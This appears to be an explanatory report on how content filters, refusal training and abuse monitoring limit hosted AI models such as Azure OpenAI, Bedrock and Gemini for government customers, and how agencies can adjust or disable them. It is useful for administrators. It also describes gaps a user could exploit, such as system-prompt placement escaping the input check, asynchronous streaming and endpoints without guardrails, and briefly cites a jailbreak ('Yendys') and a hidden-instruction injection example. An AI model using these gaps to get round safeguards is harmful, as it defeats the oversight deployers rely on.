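# Content filters on cloud-hosted AI models and how government customers can change them

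## What stands between a government user and a hosted model?

Content filters on hosted AI models are programs that check the text going into and out of a model and can block either. Hosted models run in a cloud company's data centers, and customers reach them over a network. Most are large language models, which write text or code in reply to a request (the prompt). Their output depends on their weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

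A government deployment usually involves a developer, a platform and a customer. The developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model. The platform, such as Microsoft's Azure or Amazon's Bedrock, runs the model and sells access to it. The customer is the agency, which builds or buys an application and gives its staff access. One company can be both developer and platform, as Google is when it sells Gemini models through Google Cloud. All three can limit what the user gets from the model, so the first thing to find out about any limit is who set it.

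### One request, there and back

In a hypothetical case, an analyst at a defense agency pastes an unclassified report on a roadside bombing into an in-house chat tool and asks for a one-page summary. The steps in this example follow the platforms' documentation.

The chat tool handles the analyst's message first. It usually adds standing instructions for the model (the system prompt), and often passages from the agency's own files, before sending everything to the platform.

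The bundle then reaches the input filter. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, as of April 2026, describes a system that "works alongside core models" and runs both the prompt and the completion (the answer) through separate classification models, which sort text into kinds of harmful content. If they rate the bombing report as too violent for the customer's settings, the request ends here and the analyst gets a notice from the platform instead of a summary.

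Amazon's cloud business, AWS, handles this step slightly differently. The application's call to the model names a "guardrail", a set of policies that can include content filters, forbidden topics, forbidden words and checks for sensitive information. According to AWS documentation as of September 2026, the service checks the input against all of these policies in parallel to save time.

If the prompt passes, the model writes its answer. A model trained to refuse some requests refuses them at this point, and the platform's software treats a refusal like any other text.

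The output filter then checks what the model wrote. This check is separate from the input check, so a report can pass the input filter even if its summary later fails the output filter. Microsoft says that how a customer configures its calls and designs its application can change the model's completions, and therefore how the filter acts on them. Two agencies with identical filter settings may therefore see different content blocked.

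A platform can check content at more points when a model works as an agent, meaning that it can use other software to search a database or send a message. In June 2026, Microsoft listed four points: the user's input, the tool call (the action and data that the agent proposes to send), the tool's response, and the final output. The checks on tool calls and tool responses apply only to agents, and Microsoft still labeled both as previews.

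After the last check the analyst has a summary. The platform may still examine the traffic later for signs of misuse.

### Five kinds of limit

The platform filter, which Microsoft and Amazon now also call guardrails, is the set of classifiers that the cloud platform runs on prompts and answers. On Azure, the model and the filter come from different companies. Microsoft wrote in April 2026 that it integrates OpenAI's models with "Microsoft-developed" guardrails and abuse detection models. Customers can adjust the filter within limits and need Microsoft's approval to go beyond them. The filter does not cover prompts and completions processed by audio models such as Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, according to Microsoft's April 2026 overview.

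Refusal training makes the model itself decline certain requests. Its effect is stored in the model's weights, so a customer cannot turn it off through a setting in a cloud console. The developer can change it by training the model further or by supplying another version. A customer has less control. A system prompt that explains who the users are may somewhat change which requests the model refuses, and fine-tuning (extra training on the customer's own examples), where the platform offers it, may have a larger effect.

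A developer-run classifier, like a platform filter, is a separate model that checks text. However, the AI developer runs and updates it, and the cloud customer has no setting for it. OpenAI calls the full set of safeguards it runs around its models in a deployment the "safety stack".

Abuse monitoring looks for patterns across a customer's traffic. Two hundred questions about explosives from one account in a week may suggest misuse even if a single question would not. On Azure, this monitoring can include human review. Microsoft said in July 2025 that it notifies customers of potential abuse and that they should be ready to respond to avoid an interruption of service. It also said that customers who meet extra eligibility criteria can apply to have the monitoring modified. Microsoft acknowledged that detection "may be less accurate" without human review.

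The usage policy sets out in writing what a customer may do with the model. It binds by contract, whether or not software enforces it. The best-known dispute of 2026 over military AI concerned such limits. Vincent (2026) recounts in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring mass surveillance of Americans and use in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for all "lawful purposes".

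| Limit | Who sets it | Who can change it | When it acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platform filter | Cloud platform | The customer within bounds; the platform beyond them | Before the model answers, and again before the answer reaches the user |
| Refusal training | AI developer | The developer, by further training | During the answer |
| Developer-run classifier | AI developer | The developer | Before, during or after the answer, depending on its design |
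| Abuse monitoring | Cloud platform | The platform, if it approves a customer's application | After the answer, across many requests |
| Usage policy | Developer and platform, in writing | The parties to the contract | In force throughout; enforcement comes after a breach |

Sources use the word "guardrails" for three different things. In Microsoft's and Amazon's documentation, it refers to a product, the platform filter. Vincent uses it for Anthropic's contract terms. A former defense official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) used "security guardrails" to mean the tests that two defense agencies run before they let a model onto a military network. A headline about an agency that wants guardrails removed could refer to any of these, and they have very little in common technically.

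### What switching off a filter changes

Switching off a platform filter changes the software around the model but not the model's weights. Amazon's design shows this separation most clearly because its guardrails can run without a model, so they cannot be part of its weights. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application*, in its June 2026 edition for Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, describes how an application can send text to a guardrail, labeled as input or output, and get an assessment back without calling any model. An application that searches an agency's files can use this to check an analyst's question before the search starts.

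With the filter off, the analyst with the bombing report receives the summary that the filter used to block. If the analyst instead asks how to build the bomb, nothing on the platform's side stops the question from reaching the model, but the model may still decline because of its refusal training. How reliably it declines has to be measured, since it can't be determined from the architecture alone.

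An agency can also mistake the model's own refusals for filter blocks. When staff complain, it may apply to have its filter loosened and find that nothing improves. A platform block usually appears as an error or a fixed notice, while a refusal from the model is written in ordinary prose, often with an apology or an offer of something milder.

A developer could also train a special version of its model for government that refuses different requests. This would change the model's weights, whereas changing a filter setting does not. The filter setting doesn't indicate whether a developer has trained such a version.

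### Government clouds

A government cloud is a separate region of a commercial cloud, built for public agencies and their contractors, with stricter rules on security and compliance. Azure Government and AWS GovCloud are the main American examples. The newest AI models have not always been available in these regions. In June 2023, Microsoft said its large language models ran only in its commercial cloud, so an application in Azure Government had to send each query there over Microsoft's own encrypted network and receive the answer back. Microsoft recommended that government customers using this arrangement apply to modify both their content filters and their data logging "to ensure no logging data exists in Azure commercial", and did not mention blocked questions as a reason.

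Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI service is now available in Azure Government* describes the next step, when the models moved into the government region itself. In April 2026, the newest model Microsoft listed there was GPT-5.1 (version dated November 2025), alongside older models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

Moving to a government cloud does not by itself turn off the filters. Microsoft stated in July 2025 that automated filtering "remains enabled by default" in Azure Government. However, it had not enabled all of its abuse monitoring features there, and it made the customer responsible for "reasonable technical and operational measures" to detect misuse. That statement was no longer on the page by April 2026, so the division of responsibility may have changed. If not, agencies are partly responsible for detecting misuse by their own staff.

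Government work is divided mainly by classification, but much sensitive material is unclassified. In the United States, unclassified material that law or policy keeps from the public, such as procurement files, is called controlled unclassified information (CUI). The Defense Department grades cloud environments by "Impact Level", and Vincent describes Impact Level 5 as the highest authorization for environments that hold non-public, sensitive but unclassified data. An impact level governs where data may be held and how well the environment must protect it. It does not affect what the model will or won't answer.

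Classified work runs on separate networks, cut off from the public internet and run by cleared staff, which affects the five limits differently. Refusal training is part of the model's weights, so it remains in place on a closed network. A developer-run classifier or an abuse-monitoring team needs a way to receive updates and see traffic, which someone has to build and the government has to allow. OpenAI agreed in 2026 to deploy its models in classified settings for the Defense Department, according to Business Standard's *Why OpenAI has hired ex-US Army secretary Dan Driscoll for 'security' role*. Public documentation of filter settings mostly covers unclassified systems.

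### GenAI.mil

The largest current example on the unclassified side is GenAI.mil, a web portal through which the Pentagon offers commercial AI models to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It opened on December 9, 2025, with only Google's Gemini for Government. On August 31, 2026, the department added ChatGPT Mil from OpenAI and Grok for Government from Starshield AI. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reports that both additions are accredited at Impact Level 5 for controlled unclassified information. Anthropic's Claude was also due to join until the contract dispute stopped the plan.

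When Grok launched, the department had counted more than 1.7 million unique users since the portal opened. A top defense official later put the number at more than 2 million in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published on September 24. Either the new models attracted several hundred thousand new users within a month or the two figures count users differently.

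Getting a model onto the portal can take months. Work on ChatGPT Mil began in February 2026, and in June an OpenAI official still expected it to arrive in early July. According to Nextgov's former defense official, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks, builds the environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways that an attacker might get into it or the model might get out. OpenAI and Pentagon officials both told Nextgov that they do not want to use the portal's models for combat. The models are meant for paperwork, such as planning documents, supply updates and transport requirements.

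Much less is public about the limits on what these models will answer. In its February 2026 announcement, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, OpenAI promised "safeguards at the model and platform level" that support "all lawful uses". This suggests that refusal training and some kind of filter remain in place, but OpenAI gave no settings. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, described accreditation, features and intended tasks in its launch release for ChatGPT Mil but did not mention content filters. One defense official told Nextgov that the product is "engineered in a way to be separate from the commercial model". He was discussing how sensitive data is handled, so he probably meant separate hosting. An outsider can't tell from his remark whether the weights differ from the commercial ones.

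GenAI.mil is only one of several ways to reach a hosted model. CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, listed others when it announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, including an Army workspace powered by the company Ask Sage and models embedded in the data platforms Advana and Maven Smart System. (The office became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).) Each of these products puts another company's software between the user and the model, and that company can add its own instructions and filters.

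Federal buyers have some right to find out about these additions. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) describes M-26-04, a December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. Under the memorandum, a vendor that did not develop the model may have to disclose the "classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning, content moderation and filters" it applies. The memorandum does not bind national security systems, but it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable.

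## How does Microsoft's filter decide what to block, and what can a customer change?

Microsoft's filter uses classifiers from Azure AI Content Safety, a Microsoft service that rates how harmful text and images are. Microsoft Foundry, the part of Azure where customers choose and run AI models, sends prompts and answers through these classifiers, which assign each text a severity level. The filter blocks any text whose level reaches the threshold the customer has chosen.

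Microsoft has changed its names for the filters so often that the documentation is hard to follow. In April 2026 it still described a "content filtering system". By June it was writing "Guardrails (previously content filters)", and by August the product page for Azure AI Content Safety was headed *Foundry Safety*. The form for Azure Government customers still had "Modified Content Filtering" in its title in June. The term "guardrail" covers slightly more than "content filter". Microsoft defines a guardrail as a named collection of controls, each of which specifies a risk, the points at which to look for it, and what to do if it is found.

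### From text to severity level

The classifiers check text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate its severity in each category as safe, low, medium or high. Microsoft describes them as neural multiclass classification models. In such models, a neural network usually scores every possible class, and the class with the highest score becomes the result. The analyst's report on the roadside bombing might be rated medium for violence and safe for everything else. The rating measures how harmful the text is, not the classifier's confidence.

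The violence category matters most for military users. The table shortens Microsoft's definitions for text, as of June 2026, and adds an example document that seems to fit each level.

| Severity level | Violent text at this level | A document that seems to fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | Violent terms in history, media, education or science | A museum text about a battle in 1944 |
| Low | Mentions of violent acts and death at low intensity; personal experiences of violence | A short casualty notice |
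| Medium | Graphic depictions at medium intensity; neutral references to terrorist groups and events; instructions for violence against people or infrastructure | A report that describes a bombing and names the group behind it |
| High | Terrorist propaganda; plans for attacks on people; information on the leaders and members of extremist groups | An intelligence profile of a militant commander |

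Even if the classifiers applied these definitions perfectly, the default settings, which block medium and high content, would block some military work. A reference to a terrorist group is rated medium even when it comes "without endorsement or glorification", and much of a counterterrorism office's ordinary reading would fit that description. The high level includes information about the leaders of extremist groups, which some intelligence analysts write as part of their job. Only measurement can show how often the classifiers actually block such work.

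One clause in the definition of the high severity level covers attacks "when performed by non-combatants or non-terrorists". Read literally, it excludes attacks by soldiers but also attacks by terrorists, which Microsoft can't have intended. The clause therefore doesn't make clear how the classifiers should treat a military operation order.

The image definitions have a similar problem. Microsoft gives the flags of ISIS and al-Qaeda as an example of low severity, yet lists terrorist groups and their flags under high severity. Images of weapons being used against a target are rated medium and images of graphic injuries are rated high, so battlefield photographs could easily get either rating.

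Microsoft trained and tested the text classifiers on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that accuracy and false positive rates may vary in other languages, which include Arabic, Russian and Persian.

The classifiers don't necessarily check the whole request. In the chat format that most applications use, the input check for the four harms runs on the latest user message, according to Microsoft in May 2026. If the chat tool places the bombing report in the system prompt, as a file from the agency's archive, and the analyst types only "summarize this", the input check for violence would run on those two words. The output check would still run on the summary.

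### The threshold

The customer sets a threshold for each of the four harms, separately for prompts and answers, which makes eight settings. Each can be low, medium or high, and the filter blocks everything at that level or above, so low is the strictest setting. Text at the safe level always passes.

Microsoft said in June 2026 that the default threshold is medium for all four harms, in both prompts and responses. It said in May 2026 that image-generation models have a stricter default of low.

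Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about which threshold is strictest, so customers who set thresholds from it need to read it carefully. In June 2026, a Microsoft table labeled the low threshold "Least restrictive" and the high threshold "Most restrictive". These labels are backwards, because the low threshold flags everything from low severity upward, according to the same table. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, as of December 2025, correctly describes blocking low, medium and high content as the strictest configuration.

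Microsoft's advice also contains this mistake. In May 2026, under the heading "Start restrictive, then relax", Microsoft told customers to begin with higher thresholds and adjust downward, which would start them at the lenient end. An administrator who trusted the labels could loosen an agency's filter while believing they had tightened it.

### A battlefield report under each setting

Suppose the classifiers rate the bombing report medium for violence and safe for the other harms, and the agency uses the same setting for prompts and answers.

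| Setting for violence | What happens to the report | Who can choose the setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low threshold | The filter blocks it | Any customer |
| Medium threshold (default) | The filter blocks it | Any customer |
| High threshold | It reaches the model | Any customer |
| Annotate mode | It reaches the model, and the application receives the label "medium" | Approved customers |
| Off | It reaches the model without a violence check | Approved customers |

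An agency whose documents are mostly rated medium can stop the blocking itself by raising the threshold from medium to high. It has to do this for both prompts and answers. If it changes only the prompt threshold, the filter may still block the summary, and the analyst might not realize that the prompt is no longer being blocked.

In annotate mode the classifiers still run and the application receives their results as labels, but the filter blocks nothing. For the bombing report, this offers little that the high threshold doesn't. Microsoft explained in March 2026 that labels are also available for severity levels the customer has stopped blocking, so under either setting the application can receive labels showing that the report rated medium and was not blocked. The settings differ for text that rates high, such as captured propaganda, which the high threshold blocks and annotate mode passes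 on with a label.

Annotate mode lets an agency see what its filter would have blocked. The agency could record the labels for a month, have staff review the texts rated high, and count how many were legitimate. It could also send flagged answers to a supervisor. Turning the filter off stops detection too, so the agency gets no labels. In June 2026, Microsoft didn't offer annotate mode for AI agents, only annotating and blocking together.

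### What the application receives after a block

When the filter blocks a prompt, the model produces no answer and the application gets an HTTP 400 error, the web's standard reply to a bad request. An example error message in Microsoft's *Content filtering*, as of October 2024, lists each of the four harms with its severity level and whether it triggered the block. A chat tool could use this to tell the analyst that the violence filter stopped the report. If the tool only shows "something went wrong", the analyst might blame the model.

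When the filter blocks an answer, the request still succeeds, with the code HTTP 200, but the field that records why the model stopped writing has the value "content_filter". The application usually gets no text, though Microsoft says that in rare cases it gets part of a longer answer. A program that checks only for errors would miss the block and could pass an empty or truncated summary to the analyst as if it were complete.

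If the filtering system is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, according to Microsoft's April 2026 description. The response then contains an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered", and Microsoft recommends that applications check for it. An agency that relies on the filter as a safeguard needs to make this check, because an unfiltered answer looks the same to users as a filtered one.

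### Streaming and the asynchronous filter

Chat tools often stream their answers, showing the text piece by piece while the model is still writing. In ordinary streaming, the service sends each segment once it is complete and stops when it detects content that the customer's settings block. The analyst may therefore read two paragraphs of a summary but never receive the third.

In May 2026, Microsoft said guardrails add roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds of delay at each point where they check content. A single delay is hardly noticeable, but repeated delays are more annoying.

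With the asynchronous filter, the service sends text to the user without waiting for the classifiers to finish checking it, so the user may read a passage before the filter blocks it. The service can then stop the rest of the answer, but the application would have to remove the passage already on the screen. This hardly matters for a summary of a bombing report. It matters more for an application that acts on the text automatically, for instance by copying each line into another system, because it may act before the check is finished.

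In December 2025 Microsoft described a "Streaming mode" option in the output settings. It filters content "in near-real-time" to reduce the delay, and Microsoft didn't mention any need for approval to use it. An agency can therefore weaken the protection in practice without changing a threshold.

### Checks beyond the four harms

Several other classifiers run alongside the harm filters. Most of them give a yes or no instead of a severity level, so they have no threshold to adjust.

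Prompt Shields look for attempts to manipulate the model. The version for direct attacks checks the user's message for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the model's rules. In an example from Microsoft, the user tells the model that it is now a chatbot named Yendys without any limitations. This check is on by default.

The check for indirect attacks looks for instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document or email. Microsoft's example is a line telling the system to announce a security breach on the company's blog. An agency that feeds captured files or foreign correspondence into a model has an obvious use for this check, but it was off by default in December 2025. It also works only if the application marks which parts of the prompt are documents.

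The protected material checks search the model's answers for known text, such as song lyrics, and for code that matches public repositories. Both are on by default. A customer that turns them off can lose coverage under the Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft's promise to defend customers against certain copyright claims.

Blocklists are simpler. The customer supplies words or phrases, or uses Microsoft's built-in list of profanities, and the filter blocks text that contains any of them. An agency could put the code name of a sensitive program on its list. Blocklists make the filter stricter and can apply to prompts, answers or both.

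In December 2025, Microsoft also had checks in preview for personal information in answers and for statements that the source documents don't support. Both were off by default. For GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which accept images, the default settings in Microsoft's May 2026 description include a check on prompts that ask the model to identify individuals or infer their sensitive attributes. An intelligence or police agency might well trigger this check, which is separate from the violence threshold.

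### Which changes need Microsoft's approval

As of June 2026, Microsoft states that all customers can set the severity thresholds and need approval only to turn the guardrails partially or fully off. The table combines this rule with the more detailed list from December 2025.

| Change | Who can make it | Date of Microsoft's statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the threshold for each harm to low, medium or high | Any customer | June 2026 |
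| Turning Prompt Shields and protected material checks on or off | Any customer | December 2025 |
| Adding blocklists | Any customer | December 2025 |
| Using annotate mode for the four harms | Approved customers | December 2025 |
| Turning some or all of the harm filters off | Approved customers | June 2026 |

Microsoft has called the approved status "modified content filters," and only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible program can apply for it.

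Under an older rule, customers also needed approval to block only high-severity content, so an unapproved agency could not have gotten the bombing report past the filter. That rule ended no later than October 6, 2024, though the exact date is unclear. Microsoft's table from that day lists "Yes" for the high threshold and requires approval only for "No filters" and "Annotate only". The wording was the same in March 2025. The June 2026 statement therefore confirms an option that customers had already had for at least twenty months.

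In October 2024, customers couldn't configure the filters for o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models. By December 2025, Microsoft offered configurable filters for all Azure OpenAI models.

Within an agency, the analyst can't change these settings. An administrator with the role of Foundry Account Owner or higher builds a guardrail and assigns it to a deployment, the agency's own instance of a model. Unapproved customers can't delete the controls for the four harms on prompts and answers, only override them with a different threshold. Microsoft said in May 2026 that a new assignment takes effect immediately and advised customers to test on models that aren't in live use.

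Developers can also override the deployment's guardrail for a single request by naming a different one in the request's header. An agency could use this to give its personnel office a medium threshold and its intelligence staff a high one on the same model. The setting an administrator sees may therefore not be the one that applied to a given message. The override doesn't work for requests that contain images, which get the default guardrail even if the developer names another.

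An agent's guardrail completely replaces the one on its model. In an example from Microsoft, the agent's guardrail checks for violence in the user's message and the final output but has no violence control for tools. The agent could then send violent text to a database or receive it from one without a violence check, even if the model's own guardrail includes that check.

### Which models the filter covers

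In June 2026, Microsoft's guardrails applied to all models "sold by Azure" except audio models. That included OpenAI's models, which most government customers on Azure have in mind when they discuss filters.

Models from developers other than OpenAI can come with different rules. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, as of June 2026, covers serverless deployments (where customers use a model without managing the computers behind it) in the older version of the Foundry portal. Customers can turn off filtering for these deployments with a toggle, and Microsoft doesn't mention needing approval. This seems to conflict with the general approval rule from the same month. The most likely explanation is that the toggle is for non-OpenAI models, since the December 2025 version of the approval rule specifically named Azure OpenAI models. An agency would still be wise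 to confirm this with Microsoft in writing before relying on it.

Customers using the same serverless arrangement might not notice that filtering runs only when an application reaches the model through Microsoft's Model Inference API. To get filtering through any other interface, they have to add Azure AI Content Safety separately. Embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search, have no filtering in this arrangement. For two of Meta's Llama models that accept images, Microsoft stated in May 2026 that the filters cover only the text.

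Azure treats Anthropic's Claude models differently from OpenAI's. In December 2025 Microsoft wrote that Foundry "doesn't provide built-in content filtering for Claude models at deployment time" and told customers to configure content safety themselves. By June 2026 Microsoft's guide to Claude no longer included that sentence and referred readers elsewhere for much of the detail about the models. Its removal alone doesn't show that Microsoft had added a filter. Microsoft says its guardrails cover models sold by Azure, and Claude appears to fall outside that category because customers still bought it as a partner model through the Azure Marketplace.

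Anthropic also runs its own checks. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* offers customers a choice between Azure's infrastructure and Anthropic's, but Anthropic operates the service in both cases. For deployments on Azure, Anthropic's safety systems can flag content for the company to review, and its safety classifiers send their scores to Anthropic's systems outside Azure. Microsoft also describes Anthropic as the operator and data processor.

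If an agency uses both models through one Azure account, the bombing report can therefore face different filters depending on the model. With an OpenAI model, the report has to pass Microsoft's violence threshold, which the agency can raise. With Claude, there may be no Microsoft filter unless the agency has added one, and Microsoft's approval to turn filters off wouldn't give the agency control over Anthropic's classifiers.

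## How do Amazon's and Google's filters differ from Microsoft's?

Azure filters text by default, and customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the harm filters off. Amazon Bedrock has no comparable filter until the agency builds one, and Google's recent Gemini models come with the adjustable filters off. The three companies also measure different things, so the analyst's bombing report could pass on one platform and be blocked on another even if the settings look the same.

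### Building a guardrail on Bedrock

An administrator creates a guardrail in Amazon's console, chooses what it checks, and saves it as a numbered version. The agency's application specifies that guardrail and version whenever it calls a model. An account can hold several guardrails, so the agency could build one for its personnel office and another for its analysts.

A numbered version freezes the agency's settings but not Amazon's classifiers. As of September 2026, AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* states that AWS updates the underlying models automatically and advises customers to keep testing. The same report could therefore pass the filter in March and fail in June even if the agency changed nothing.

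The content filters cover six categories. The table shortens the definitions in AWS's undated *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* and adds Prompt Attack from Amazon's other documentation.

| Category | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Hate | Attacks on people because of their race, religion, national origin or another identity |
| Insults | Demeaning, humiliating or mocking language |
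| Sexual | Sexual interest, activity or arousal |
| Violence | Glorification of physical injury, or threats to inflict it |
| Misconduct | Requests for, or information about, committing crimes or harming and defrauding people |
| Prompt Attack | Jailbreaks and other attempts to manipulate the model |

Amazon defines violence more narrowly than Microsoft does. On Azure, a neutral reference to a terrorist group counts as medium severity. Amazon's definition mentions only glorification and threats, so a factual report on a roadside bombing shouldn't count as violent. An agency would have to test whether the classifier follows the definition that closely. A question about how to build the bomb fits Amazon's Misconduct category better than its Violence category.

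The administrator also writes the messages that users see after a block. A guardrail has one message for blocked prompts and one for blocked answers, whichever category caused the block. Mentioning the filter in both would help staff tell a block from a refusal by the model.

### What each strength blocks

For each category, the classifier assigns the text a confidence level of NONE, LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH. The customer chooses a filter strength for each category, also from None to High, and can choose different strengths for prompts and answers. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, as of August 2026, the Low strength blocks only text classed with HIGH confidence. Medium blocks HIGH and MEDIUM, and High blocks everything except text classed as NONE.

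AWS gives the example of a statement classed as Hate with HIGH confidence, Violence with MEDIUM and Insults with LOW. It is classed as NONE for Sexual, so the Sexual filter never blocks it. The table shows how each filter strength treats this statement.

| Filter strength | Hate filter (HIGH confidence) | Violence filter (MEDIUM confidence) | Insults filter (LOW confidence) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
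| None | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Low | Blocks it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Medium | Blocks it | Blocks it | Allows it |
| High | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |

A block in any one category stops the whole statement. If the agency uses the same strength for every category, the statement gets through only at None. An office that studies extremist propaganda could keep some filtering by setting Hate to None, Violence to Low and Insults to Medium. However, Hate has to be set to None because even Low blocks this statement, so the office would have no protection against hateful content.

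Amazon's scale also runs opposite to Azure's, with "high" being the strictest filter strength on Bedrock but the most lenient threshold on Azure. An administrator who moves an application from Azure to Bedrock and keeps the setting at "high" would switch from the most lenient filter to the strictest.

The word "none" is also confusing because it has three meanings here. As a confidence level, it means the classifier found nothing harmful. As a strength, it means there is no filter. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig*, an undated reference page for developers, also lists NONE as an action, which means the guardrail reports what it detects but lets the text through. The console calls this action "Detect (no action)".

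Detect works roughly like Azure's annotate mode, and AWS doesn't mention needing approval to use it. To see what a strict filter would block, an agency would set the strength to High and the action to Detect. If it set the strength to None instead, it would get no results.

### Confidence against severity

Confidence is the classifier's estimate of how likely a text is to belong in a harmful category, while severity is how bad the text is. Google's *Safety settings*, as of October 2026, illustrates the difference with the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". Google suggests that the first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, while a reader might consider the second more severe.

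The two measures can rank texts in opposite orders, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a text belongs at each of four severity levels, including "safe". Its confidence that the text is harmful is 1 minus the probability of "safe", and its severity rating is the most probable level.

| Text | Safe | Low | Medium | High | Confidence of harm | Severity rating |
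| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A plain account of a fistfight | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 | Low |
| An ambiguous message that may be an attack plan | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.60 | High |
| A vaguer version of the same message | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Safe |

A filter that blocks at a confidence of 0.8 or more stops the fistfight and allows the possible attack plan. A severity filter set to block medium and above does the reverse. Both allow the vaguer message, so even a severity filter can miss the worst material. The real classifiers may calculate their levels differently, but the same reversal can occur whenever a system measures only confidence or only severity.

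Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, as of July 2026, gives an example of an answer that scored 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content and 0.43 for its severity. Google's system labels these scores high and medium. A filter that blocks only high probability would stop this answer, but one that blocks only high severity would let it through.

This difference matters most to an agency that wants to loosen a filter rather than turn it off. On Azure, raising the violence threshold from medium to high lets through moderately violent reports and still blocks the most extreme material. Amazon's strength settings don't separate text by severity. Lowering the strength from High to Low lets through text that the classifier is less sure is violent, even if it is extreme, and still blocks text that is mildly but obviously violent. If the classifier is highly confident that the bombing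 report is violent, the report passes only with the violence filter at None or in Detect mode.

Amazon has recently added a way to measure severity. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (June 2026) describes InvokeGuardrailChecks, a service that returns severity and confidence scores. An application can request these checks without creating a guardrail first. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, the service doesn't block anything, so the agency's own software has to decide what to do with each score. An agency could use the scores to build something like Azure's threshold, but would have to write and maintain that part itself.

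### Topics, words and languages

A guardrail can contain other policies besides the six content filters. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, also undated, lists several:

- Denied topics are subjects that the customer describes in ordinary language. An agency could describe "advice on individual security clearance cases", and the guardrail would try to block questions and answers about them.
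- Word filters block exact words or phrases, including a ready-made list of profanities.
- Sensitive information filters block or mask personal details such as Social Security numbers.
- Other checks look for answers that the source documents don't support or that break a set of logical rules.

None of these policies cover the "reasoning content" that some models produce while working toward an answer. If an agency's chat tool displays that text, users may read passages that the guardrail did not check.

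AWS offers two tiers of classifier for content filters and denied topics. It introduced the Standard tier on June 24, 2025, saying that it understood context better, handled typing errors and supported up to 60 languages (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics*, 2025). The older Classic tier supports only English, French and Spanish. An agency that works with Arabic or Russian documents would need the Standard tier and should check that it covers those languages.

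According to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, as of November 2026, the Standard tier also allows 1,000 characters to describe a denied topic, compared with 200 in Classic. Unlike Classic, it looks for harmful content within computer code, such as in comments and variable names.

To use the Standard tier, a customer has to opt in to cross-Region inference, which lets AWS send text to another of its regions for checking. AWS's *Supported Regions for cross-Region guardrail inference* lists separate routing for AWS GovCloud, which sends text only between GovCloud's two regions, US-East and US-West. This limit could reassure a government customer that chose a government cloud to control where its data goes.

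It is less clear whether both GovCloud regions offer the tiers. In November 2026, AWS's list of regions that support them included US-West but not US-East, although its undated routing list shows that requests can come from both. An agency with systems in US-East would have to confirm with AWS that the tiers are available there. The choice of models in GovCloud is a separate question, since AWS publishes Impact Level 4 and 5 approvals model by model.

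### Calls without a guardrail

Bedrock applies none of these content filters unless the application names a guardrail or an administrator has enforced one. AWS writes that a guardrail evaluates prompts and answers "if a guardrail is used". Clearer evidence comes from AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (as of November 2026), which says that for models that don't support guardrails, a request that names one fails, while the same request without it succeeds.

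The model's refusal training and any classifier the developer runs still apply. AWS tells customers they can add their own checks on what users type.

At least one check doesn't depend on a guardrail. In April 2026, AWS said it would block image inputs in which its automated abuse detection found apparent child sexual abuse material. A later version, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, extends the block to images that a model produces.

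Amazon's Nova models also have built-in moderation. AWS's *Amazon Nova Lite and Pro Customizable Content Moderation Settings* describes two main controls, the model's training and a separate "output model" that checks its answers. Customers with an approved business use can ask their AWS account manager to adjust the moderation. They can have it adjusted for security (such as malware) alone, for safety (including weapons), sensitive content and fairness together, or for all four areas. Protections for children and for privacy stay on in every case. The option was available only in the commercial region in Northern Virginia when AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) announced it in October 2025.

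Guardrails don't work with some models, including some of OpenAI's newest. In November 2026, AWS listed GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 among the models that don't support them. Guardrails also don't work on "bedrock-mantle", one of the two endpoints (web addresses that receive an application's calls) through which Bedrock offers models. As of August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was available only through bedrock-mantle and only in two commercial regions, according to AWS's *GPT-5.6 Sol*.

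The same OpenAI model can thus have a filter by default on Azure and no way to attach one on Bedrock. An agency can still filter the model on Bedrock with the ApplyGuardrail service, which checks any text that an application sends it. The developer has to make the application send the prompt for checking, call the model, and then send the answer for checking, because Bedrock won't run either check automatically.

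### How administrators can force a guardrail on everyone

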